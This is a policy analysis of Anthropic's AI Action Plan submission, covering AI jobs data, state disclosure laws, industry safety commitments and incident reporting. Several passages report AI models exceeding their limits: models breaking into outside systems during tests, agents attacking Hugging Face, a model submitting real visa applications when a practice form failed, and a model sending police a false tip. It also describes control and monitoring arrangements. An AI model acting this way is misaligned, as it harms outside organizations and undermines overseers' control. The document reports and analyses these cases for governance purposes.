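The Labor Department has dropped "Research" from the name of its AI Workforce Hub. In March 2026 Keith Sonderling, then the deputy secretary, described the hub partly as a home for AI literacy materials, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported that a department official said in April that a public portal of government and private data would open in "the coming months". That summer, the Department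 of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described the portal in the future tense. The page listed 41 founding partners that had promised to share data and insights, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, possibly because Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products.

By August Sonderling was acting secretary. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) quoted him as saying that "the government does not have the data". He said that large technology companies did, and that the department had signed data-sharing agreements with many of them. His account undercuts the Plan's idea of relying on data that agencies already collect, and supports Anthropic's view that the government needed new information.

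Company data could fill some of the gaps, but it has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's Index, and the companies can choose what to share. Sonderling promised to publish the findings, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Plan.

He also told Axios that he expects AI to assist workers more than replace them and to create new jobs. He may be right, but scenario planning is most valuable for outcomes that officials think unlikely. If the hub considers only mild effects, the government will have no plan for severe ones.

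### New questions about AI

The Census Bureau has done more than the Labor Department. It runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, each time contacting about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample. Only 10% to 15% of those contacted, or 20,000 to 30,000 businesses, respond. In September 2023, when the bureau first asked about AI, 3.7% of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%.

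In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", so a restaurant that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would now count. The rate of AI use rose to about 17%, a bigger increase than in the previous two years combined. Researchers can't separate the effect of the new wording from real growth because they have no overlapping results. The government shutdown had stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*.

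On the new measure, 24.6% of businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consulting firm Kent Applied. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the rate was about 40% among businesses with at least 250 employees.

The wording changed again on 19 October, when the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with Trump's executive order on the term. The bureau explains in the new question that this used to be called AI, but some owners who use a chatbot for email may still not count it as superintelligence.

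Private measures of AI use are often much higher than government ones. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure seems to come from Ramp, an expense management company whose customers are not a representative sample. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. Executives may know more about their company's technology than the person who fills in a government form, but this survey also covered a wider range of technologies, including robotics.

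From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of questions on which parts of a business use AI and whether it has taken over employees' tasks. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) announced the results on 7 May. Anthropic's request counts as partly carried out, because these questions provided some of what it had wanted from the Annual Business Survey, and much sooner than that survey would have. The credit belongs mostly to the bureau, which had run a first set of such questions in the winter of 2023–24, before Anthropic asked.

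The other two survey requests appear not to have been carried out. Beech's guide to federal data, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), lists no AI questions in the time use survey. Beech also reports that O*NET averages only 71 observations per occupation, some dating back to 2006.

### What the data show about jobs

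Of the businesses using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% said it had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had raised employment and 2.0% said it had lowered it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compared these answers with those from two years earlier and found little difference. AI had helped employees with their existing work at 44% of the businesses that used it, taken over a task from an employee at 10%, and introduced a new task at 11%.

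Among businesses where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. Businesses reporting a large number were still only about one in 800 overall, since 18% of all businesses used AI and 10% of those had given it an employee's task.

Most businesses had not adopted AI very deeply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of businesses using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. For employment, Anthropic's prediction that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning of more visible, large-scale economic effects" looks too early.

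The survey doesn't record how many jobs a company cut, however, so a company that cut five gives the same answer as one that cut 500. The answers are also from last winter, and AI has improved and spread a good deal since.

The most active dispute is about young workers. Goldschlag describes a Stanford study of payroll records, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones. Other researchers found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or that remote work predicted weak hiring of young people better than AI did. The government's monthly household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, covers too few people to settle the dispute and has no regular questions about AI.

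### The case for existing surveys

Some experts think the government already measures AI reasonably well. Ron Jarmin, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, says in the slides for *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* that official statistics are "in much better shape than in 1999", when the internet was spreading. He points to AI questions in three business surveys and to a mature database that links employers with their employees. Tabarrok calls the Census results "unusually direct evidence from a very large sample". Adding questions also takes up respondents' time, and fewer people are already answering government surveys.

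Beech replies that nobody has linked the relevant data. The Census Bureau's surveys show which businesses use AI, and its employer database shows what happens to people's jobs and pay. Goldschlag recommends linking the two, which would let researchers compare hiring and layoffs at similar companies that do and don't use AI. This would require no new survey questions, so it fits the Plan's instruction to use existing data. It might also be more valuable than anything Anthropic requested.

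It would still not show which occupations were shrinking, because the database records a person's industry but not their occupation. Washington State has begun requiring employers to report occupations, and Goldschlag suggests collecting them from tax returns too. The defenders of existing surveys are probably right that the government can detect a large national change in employment, but their case is weaker for a change that hits junior programmers while total employment stays the same.

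### The statistical agencies and Congress

All of this depends on agencies that are under strain. Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025 after weak jobs reports and, without offering evidence, accused her of rigging the data. The next month, 40 economists asked the Labor Department for better data on AI and jobs, according to HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI’s impact on the jobs market* (2025). In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025), they requested special AI questions in the monthly household survey and a larger sample, which the government had last expanded in 2001. The Senate confirmed BLS economist Brett Matsumoto as the new commissioner in August 2026.

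A Commerce Department order then restricted how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis protect confidential answers. It bans noise infusion, a common method that makes small random changes to published figures so that nobody can work out a single company's answer. APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, says this leaves the agencies with two of the oldest and crudest methods. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports complaints that the order bypassed the usual public and expert review.

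Noise makes figures for small groups less accurate, but the main alternative is to withhold those figures altogether. Goldschlag found that about 28% of the state-level figures in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey are already withheld. If agencies withhold more, they will start with figures for small industries and occupations, where the effects of AI may appear first.

Congress is considering two bipartisan bills on AI and employment data, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Neither seems to have become law. According to the summary in AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), the PREPARE Act would have the government collect data on AI adoption and forecast changes in employment, and would require companies to disclose AI-related layoffs.

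Companies may struggle to meet the last requirement honestly. A business that adopts AI, reorganizes a department and loses a customer in the same year may not know why it needs fewer people. Goldschlag expects companies' own assessments to become less reliable the longer they use AI. Some would also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role, since blaming it for layoffs can impress investors and anger employees.

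## Disclosure of safety testing by AI companies

In the conclusion of its submission, outside the six headings, Anthropic also asked the administration to "encourage" AI companies to share more about how they develop and test their models and protect them from theft. It hoped the companies would arrive at a common standard. The Plan left this request out. California and New York have since passed laws that require much of the disclosure Anthropic wanted, while the federal government has relied on voluntary promises.

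### From encouragement to a requirement

The stated purpose of the March recommendation was to give the federal government the information it needed, and Anthropic did not ask companies to publish anything. It also did not ask for a law, name an agency or set a deadline, and a company that shared nothing would have faced no consequences.

The timing probably partly explains why Anthropic did not ask for mandatory reporting. Biden's main AI order had directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order about six weeks before Anthropic filed its submission, so Anthropic would have been asking him to restore a policy he had just abolished.

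On 7 July 2025 Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, when they released a model, a summary of their tests. Lying about compliance would be illegal, and smaller companies would be exempt. On the day the Plan came out, Anthropic called public reporting on safety tests "essential" and said it would have liked the Plan to do more. The complaint was slightly unfair, since Anthropic had asked the White House only to encourage disclosure, and the agencies had cleared the Plan's text by July.

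Anthropic's main evidence that a disclosure requirement would be affordable was that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. One argument for a law is that a company can change a voluntary framework whenever it becomes inconvenient. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a central promise from its framework, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. A disclosure law would not have prevented that, but it would stop a company from quietly withdrawing its framework altogether.

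The best objection to mandatory disclosure is that required reports may be less informative than voluntary ones. If a false statement can lead to a fine, lawyers will want to remove every sentence that might turn out to be wrong. Published test results can also help attackers choose a model. Both problems are manageable if the law lets companies withhold dangerous details, though companies could also use any exception to hide embarrassing results.

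### The Plan's research and funding measures

The Plan's text in AGORA has two sections on understanding AI models better. The first covers research on interpretability (working out why a model produced a particular answer), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. DARPA would lead a program on all three, and the government would give them priority in its next research strategy.

The second section is about evaluations. NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies test the AI they use, and federal science agencies would support research on how to measure models. CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. "Over time", regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

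Anthropic praised the plan's recommendations on interpretability and control research. Better measurement would also make a disclosure standard more useful, because companies' test results are hard to compare if they used different tests. But agencies could carry out all these recommendations without any company revealing how it tested a model, so Anthropic's disclosure request counts as left out of the plan.

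The Plan is much more direct about state laws. The Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies that fund AI projects so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if its rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would check whether state AI rules interfere with its work. The Plan recognizes states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not explain how an agency should tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

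### The case for one national standard

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Three weeks later, Anthropic said it shared the administration's worry about a "burdensome patchwork" of state laws and would prefer a single national standard. But it called the ten-year ban "too blunt an instrument" and opposed preventing states from acting if the federal government did not.

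The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for laws that affect how a model behaves. A developer cannot easily run one model for Colorado and another for Texas, so the strictest state may set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Complying with fifty different laws would also cost a startup far more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google.

It is relatively easy to comply with several states' disclosure laws at once. For example, if one state requires a report within 72 hours of a developer discovering a serious incident and another allows 15 days, a developer that discovers one on a Monday can send both states the same report on Thursday. The work increases if states define an incident differently or require different forms, but it is still mostly paperwork.

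Anthropic's forecast made a ten-year ban on state AI laws look reckless, because a ban that began in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, about eight years after Anthropic expected powerful AI to have arrived. The ban would also have weakened the case for a federal law. Companies that dislike having several state laws have a reason to support one national rule, but if Congress had already blocked the states, opponents of regulation could have refused to negotiate.

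In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture the regulatory process and of being chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Amodei answered that the California bill Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good reply to the charge about startups, but the suspicion that an established company likes rules it already follows is harder to dispel. Still, rules that cover only the largest developers put the burden on Anthropic and its main competitors.

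### The California and New York laws

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Information about their safety protocols |
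| What they report to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws are binding and close to Anthropic's July proposal. California's law also protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may leave trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety out of their disclosures. The state can accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own, which would reduce the number of different rules companies must follow while keeping the state law in force.

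The fines are small for such large companies. A $1 million penalty would have equaled a little over an hour of Anthropic's income in October 2025. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably matter more. Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face have cited the California law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They argue that OpenAI is still responsible even though the agents acted autonomously.

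California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the strange things AI agents did in 2026 would probably not qualify.

### The December 2025 order and Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump went well beyond the Plan by signing an order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. It also required the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a $42 billion federal broadband program.

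The First Amendment argument has some basis. Courts generally let governments require companies to state plain facts about their products, but they have been more skeptical of laws that force companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A company's judgment about the chance of catastrophe is closer to opinion than a list of tests, which is clearly factual.

The same order told the FCC to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. On paper, this was the closest the White House had come to the common standard Anthropic had proposed. The FCC does not seem to have adopted one, and since it regulates communications, a court might well find that it has no power to do so. The order binds only federal agencies, so California's law stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

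Congress seems to have enacted neither a safety testing requirement for AI developers nor a ban on state AI laws by early December 2026. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make advanced AI developers submit to an Energy Department evaluation program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Supporters of a ban on state laws tried and failed to attach one to the defense bill late that year, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress proposals for overriding state rules on AI development. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal safety legislation in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

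### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all admitted that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that were supposed to be controlled. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

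1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keeping models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

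Under this arrangement, the information goes only to the company, its auditor and its board, not to the government or the public. TechSpot noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, and that the agreement mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it.

The design resembles financial auditing, in which public companies also have internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. But financial auditors follow detailed accounting standards and publish their opinions, and regulators can punish both the auditor and the company. AI auditors have no agreed standard yet. The signatories promised to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and the results could matter more than the four layers.

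Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and Elon Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but thought such codes were hard to ignore while calls for regulation were growing. His view seems about right, because a public promise by the leaders of six companies gives journalists, employees and perhaps judges something to hold them to. The agreement states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

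Securities law already requires more disclosure than the Joint Commitment does. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in autumn 2026 and warned investors in its prospectus that the autonomy of its models could increase the potential for harm and expose the company to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that misleads investors about such risks can face penalties. But these disclosures are meant to cover what could reduce the value of investors' shares, which leaves out much that matters to other people.

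### Reporting AI incidents to the government

In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put four officials in charge: Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and fix them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

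The case behind it involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

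The administration's three arrangements from that autumn cover different information:

| | Who reports | What | To whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | The six companies' control teams and auditors | Whether the controls work | A committee of the company's board | No |
| The Force's instruction | AI developers | Incidents and how they are fixing them | Federal officials | Worded as an order, with no law behind it |
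| Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Developers that choose to | Control incidents and near-misses | The three agencies | No |

The guidance came out the day after the Force's first formal meeting. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes cases where an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, because those need a different fix. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

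The visa applications fit this definition well. They would probably not have been a critical safety incident under California's binding definition, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. The voluntary federal definition is therefore broader, and more useful for spotting a pattern before someone gets hurt.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. Its leaders still warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Developers have reason to take this seriously because the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. But such a threat comes with no deadline, definition of an offense or right of appeal, so companies cannot know in advance what will get them into trouble.

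Another Anthropic incident shows how hard it is to write a good reporting deadline. In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay of about two months. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic could have met a similar deadline and the police would still have waited until autumn. The guidance addresses the time before discovery by asking developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did.

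Legal risk is also an obstacle to disclosure. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed and when engineers knew about it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The administration has made this problem worse by turning to legal liability to enforce AI safety, a shift that Eastland (2026) describes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. In July 2025, the Plan had instead recommended reviewing past Federal Trade Commission cases to remove theories of liability that burdened AI.

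Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA program that removes names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. In November the Force similarly recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But the proposal was for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, so it might help a bank hacked by a model, though it seems to offer nothing to the model's developer. It also would not stop private lawsuits.

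Anthropic's closing request has been only partly carried out. The government now encourages companies to report problems to it, and Executive Order 14409 gives it early access to some models if their developers agree. The government has not produced a common standard for disclosing tests or security practices, and CAISI no longer publishes its own evaluations. State laws determine what developers must disclose about their testing, in California now and in New York from January.

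That could change by mid-February 2027, when the Force's 120 days run out. Michael is supposed to build the reporting system, and the president's science advisers are to write a report that covers "model control and accountability", although Stan reported that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could produce the common standard Anthropic wanted in March 2025, but it would fall short of the July proposal unless it also required companies to publish their results, which the Joint Commitment does not do.

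## Whether Anthropic's submission influenced the Plan

On the day the Plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the Plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. Anthropic probably meant only that the two documents agree, not that its submission shaped the Plan, since it ended the same statement by crediting "a shared understanding" of what AI could do. The documents do agree on many points, but the case for influence is weak because other organizations had asked for most of what the Plan adopted, and the Plan took up very little that only Anthropic had asked for.

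### Five other comments

Several organizations sent the White House comments on the same subjects about a week after Anthropic. Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's on 13 March, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is dated the same day. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards on AI, sent 26 recommendations the next day. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, filed on 15 March, the last day. The Frontier Model Forum commented too, but Anthropic is one of its six members, so its support for an Anthropic request is not independent.

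| Anthropic's request | Who else made it | Rating against the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and strengthen government testing of models | OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Institute for Progress | Adopted |
| Speed up federal permits | OpenAI, Google, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Institute for Progress | Adopted |
| Remove rules that hinder federal use of AI | OpenAI, Google | Adopted |
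| More money for BIS | Google, Institute for Progress | Changed |
| Share threat intelligence with AI companies | OpenAI, Google | Changed |
| Control the H20 | Institute for Progress; OpenAI, as a possibility | Left out |
| Lower the 1,700-chip threshold | Institute for Progress | Left out |
| 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 | None of the five | Left out |
| Three requests for survey data | None of the five | One changed, two left out |
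| Study the tax base | None of the five | Left out |

The Institute for Progress argued against the 1,700-chip threshold at greater length than Anthropic did. It calculated that 60 shell companies could import 100,000 H100s without a license. It wanted a much lower limit in countries suspected of smuggling, with extra chips for buyers who accepted safeguards such as location tracking. For the H20, it proposed a specific rule restricting any data center chip with more than two terabytes per second of built-in memory bandwidth. Lehane also suggested that controls on China could expand to chips for large-scale inference, so Anthropic was not the only AI developer to raise the idea.

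The power target seems to have been Anthropic's own. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared four large companies' requests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted faster permits for transmission lines, but only Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts.

Six of the eight bulleted requests that the Plan adopted have a clear counterpart in at least one of the other comments. The other two, making adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority and starting federal adoption with the largest civilian programs, are the best candidates for Anthropic's influence. But an official could easily have thought of either without help, and the White House relied on an existing government category of "high impact" service providers for the civilian programs.

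Some of the Plan's details are closer to other people's comments than to Anthropic's:

- OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for back doors and malign influence, which the Plan assigns to CAISI.
- The Institute for Progress wanted an ambitious program of interpretability research, possibly run through defense agencies. The Plan gives one to DARPA.
- Both organizations proposed categorical exclusions from environmental review, while Anthropic asked only for faster reviews with enforced timelines.
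- OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The Plan could not do that, but it does discourage such laws. Anthropic's submission did not mention state AI laws at all.

Other organizations' proposals also matched the Plan, so a match alone doesn't show that Anthropic's submission influenced it. A day after the Plan came out, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) pointed to matches with the foundation's own proposals on scientific data, open models, energy and government adoption.

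### The full set of comments

The Institute for Progress' *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) selected 721 comments from organizations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them, and sorted these into 20 topics. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, or about 24%. There were 721 on security, 605 on evidence of AI's risks, 476 on procurement and 194 on export controls. A recommendation could fall under several topics, so the counts overlap.

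Many of Anthropic's requests appear among the recurring themes, including faster permits, leases of federal land, security standards for AI companies, a bigger budget for BIS, controls on the H20, and a well-funded testing center. The think tank had filed a comment itself and described only the topics that interested it, so its list is weak evidence of how many people wanted new survey questions.

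How often commenters recommended a policy was a poor guide to whether the White House would adopt it. Export controls made up only 4% of the recommendations but feature prominently in the Plan. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared 755 organizations' comments with the Plan and concluded that the White House had gone further than commenters on export controls, chip manufacturing and military AI. The Plan recommended no privacy law and no guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, though many organizations had asked for both. IAPP sorted the material by judgment and gave no counts, but its examples are easy to check.

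Anthropic may also have influenced the Plan indirectly. It was among the first companies to publish its proposals, as *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported on 6 March. Organizations that filed a week later could have borrowed from them. That is possible for the chip threshold, although the Institute for Progress proposed a different remedy, and it and Anthropic may both have drawn on the same debate about the Diffusion Rule.

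### How much a match can prove

A match between Anthropic's submission and the Plan is good evidence of influence only if the White House would probably not have written the same thing anyway. Suppose that, before reading the Plan, someone puts the chance that Anthropic influenced a recommendation at 30%. Faster permits were so popular, and so close to what Trump already wanted, that the Plan was perhaps 95% likely to include them without Anthropic. Finding them there raises the estimate only to 31%.

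The 50-gigawatt target is a much better test. If the Plan had a 2% chance of including that figure without Anthropic's influence and a 50% chance with it, its presence would have raised the estimate to about 91%, and its absence lowers the estimate to about 18%. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable ones would give the same pattern. Teachers who suspect cheating look for shared mistakes for the same reason, since two students can both easily get the right answer on their own.

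A statement from the people who wrote the Plan would be better evidence. A federal agency writing a regulation normally has to answer the important comments in writing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, treats such a response as the sign that officials seriously engaged with the evidence. The Plan is not a regulation, and the White House does not seem to have published such a response. According to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the administration said only that it would use the comments and their themes.

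Dean Ball, the Plan's main drafter, has said more than anyone else about how it was written, and he singled out specific comments on power for data centers as useful. That description seems to fit the Institute for Progress, which cited individual sections of the environmental regulations, better than Anthropic, which covered energy in a page and left the details to the agencies. Anthropic's submission may have helped too, but Ball's account gives no particular reason to think so.

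Companies could also speak to the White House directly. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane called the administration "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations about AI strategy. Anthropic may have had similar conversations, and they could have mattered more than its ten-page submission, which was one of 10,000 comments. Amodei did talk with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania in July 2025, but by then the agencies were clearing the last of the text.

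### Criticism of the submission's framing

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on a copy of Anthropic's summary of its submission was disappointed that it covered only misuse and beating China, and left out accidents. The commenter wanted Anthropic to admit that AI could do harm without anyone misusing it, and that preventing this might mean changing what companies build, because testing a finished model would not be enough. If AI were a car, the commenter wrote, "we should install seatbelts and maybe institute a speed limit".

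The criticism is mostly right. Anthropic built the submission around its forecast of powerful AI but did not discuss what might happen if such a system pursued the wrong goal. The one exception is its request for a study of what security might become necessary to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models. Anthropic did not ask for research on interpretability or alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), although it does a great deal of both. Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, wanted a confidential channel through which AI companies could report dangerous behavior by their models.

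One defense is that Anthropic was writing for its audience. The new administration had made clear that it disliked safety talk, and a company that wanted to save the government's testing center had good reason to present it as protection against weapons and China. Testers who can measure whether a model helps with biological weapons can also learn to measure whether it evades its controls. The LessWrong commenter half accepted this, guessing that national security testing was partly code for letting some alignment work continue, but thought it was not enough.

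But the White House was more receptive than this defense assumes. The Plan recommends research on interpretability and AI control, so Anthropic could probably have asked for it in March without much risk. Accidents also became a much bigger political issue in 2026, after AI models broke into real organizations' systems.

Other readers saw Anthropic as unusually concerned with safety. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 comments for *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper published before the Plan. They found that hardly anyone in the industry argued for safety and called Anthropic a "notable exception". They also grouped it with the "national security hawks". Both labels fit, and they are compatible with the commenter's disappointment, since Anthropic can say more about safety than Meta or Amazon but much less than a safety researcher would like.

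The Harvard paper somewhat overstates Anthropic's position. Carvão and colleagues write that Anthropic advocated mandatory evaluations, but it wanted evaluations to be mandatory only if evidence showed critical national security risks. They also quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse" the export control regime, but the submission's wording is "significantly harm".

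A friendlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, recommended the document as an insight into the priorities of Anthropic's policy team. That is a good reason to read it, though a comment written to persuade a particular White House may reflect what a company thinks it can get more than what it believes.

### The October 2025 exchange with David Sacks

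In mid-October 2025, less than three months after signing the Plan, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning getting the government to write rules that favor an established company over its competitors. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of where AI was heading.

The March submission is poor evidence for that charge. Anthropic did not ask the White House for binding rules on developers, and a company seeking regulatory capture would presumably have asked for some. Sacks had a better case when he blamed Anthropic for state regulation. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House to override state AI laws, while Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws and then supported California's disclosure law. Sacks also came from venture capital, and Carvão and colleagues found venture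 capital firms the most hostile to regulation of the industry groups they studied.

Amodei responded on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in a statement about "inaccurate claims." He listed Anthropic's government contracts, its public praise for the Plan, and an advisory council that included former senior Trump officials. He agreed with Vice President JD Vance that policy should maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms. He answered the charge that Anthropic was hurting startups by saying that it sold to tens of thousands of them and had proposed an early version of the California law's exemption for smaller companies. The point about sales is a decent argument, because a company rarely wants to harm its own customers.

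Amodei was less candid about how far he disagreed with the administration. He wrote that Anthropic had objected to "a single proposed amendment" in Trump's budget bill, the ban on state AI laws. That was accurate about the bill, but he left out the company's objection to H20 sales. He also complained about American chips in Chinese data centers without mentioning that the administration had allowed some of those chips to be sold there. He evidently wanted to keep arguing about chips while avoiding a fight with Trump.

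The statement repaired relations only briefly, if at all. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December, and in February 2026 he told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Defense Department.

### Requests that ran against administration policy

None of this could have affected the Plan, which was already public when Sacks made his accusation. But by July 2025 some of Anthropic's requests conflicted with the administration's policy, and the Plan left out export controls on the H20, a reduced limit on license-free chip orders, export restrictions on model weights, and the encouragement of safety disclosure.

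The H20 decision shows that the merits of a comment counted for little once Trump had decided. If the White House had published the Plan in June, before the H20 restriction was reversed, it could have endorsed the restriction without embarrassment.

The testing center is the main exception. It was a Biden creation that many Republicans distrusted, but it still got a larger role. Anthropic had asked the administration to preserve it, but the administration changed its name and dropped the emphasis on safety. That outcome better fits the wording of OpenAI, which had suggested "reimagining" the institute, and the Institute for Progress, which wanted to "reform" it around national security.

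The Plan left out eleven of the thirty bulleted requests, but only those on the H20 and the limit on small orders clearly conflicted with what the administration was doing. Nobody in the White House had campaigned against faster security clearances, technical standards for confidential computing or a question about chatbots in the American Time Use Survey. Some requests like these would have needed new money or the cooperation of Congress, which Ball was trying to avoid. They were also narrow and easy to drop, since they had no strong supporter and Anthropic was often the only one asking for them.
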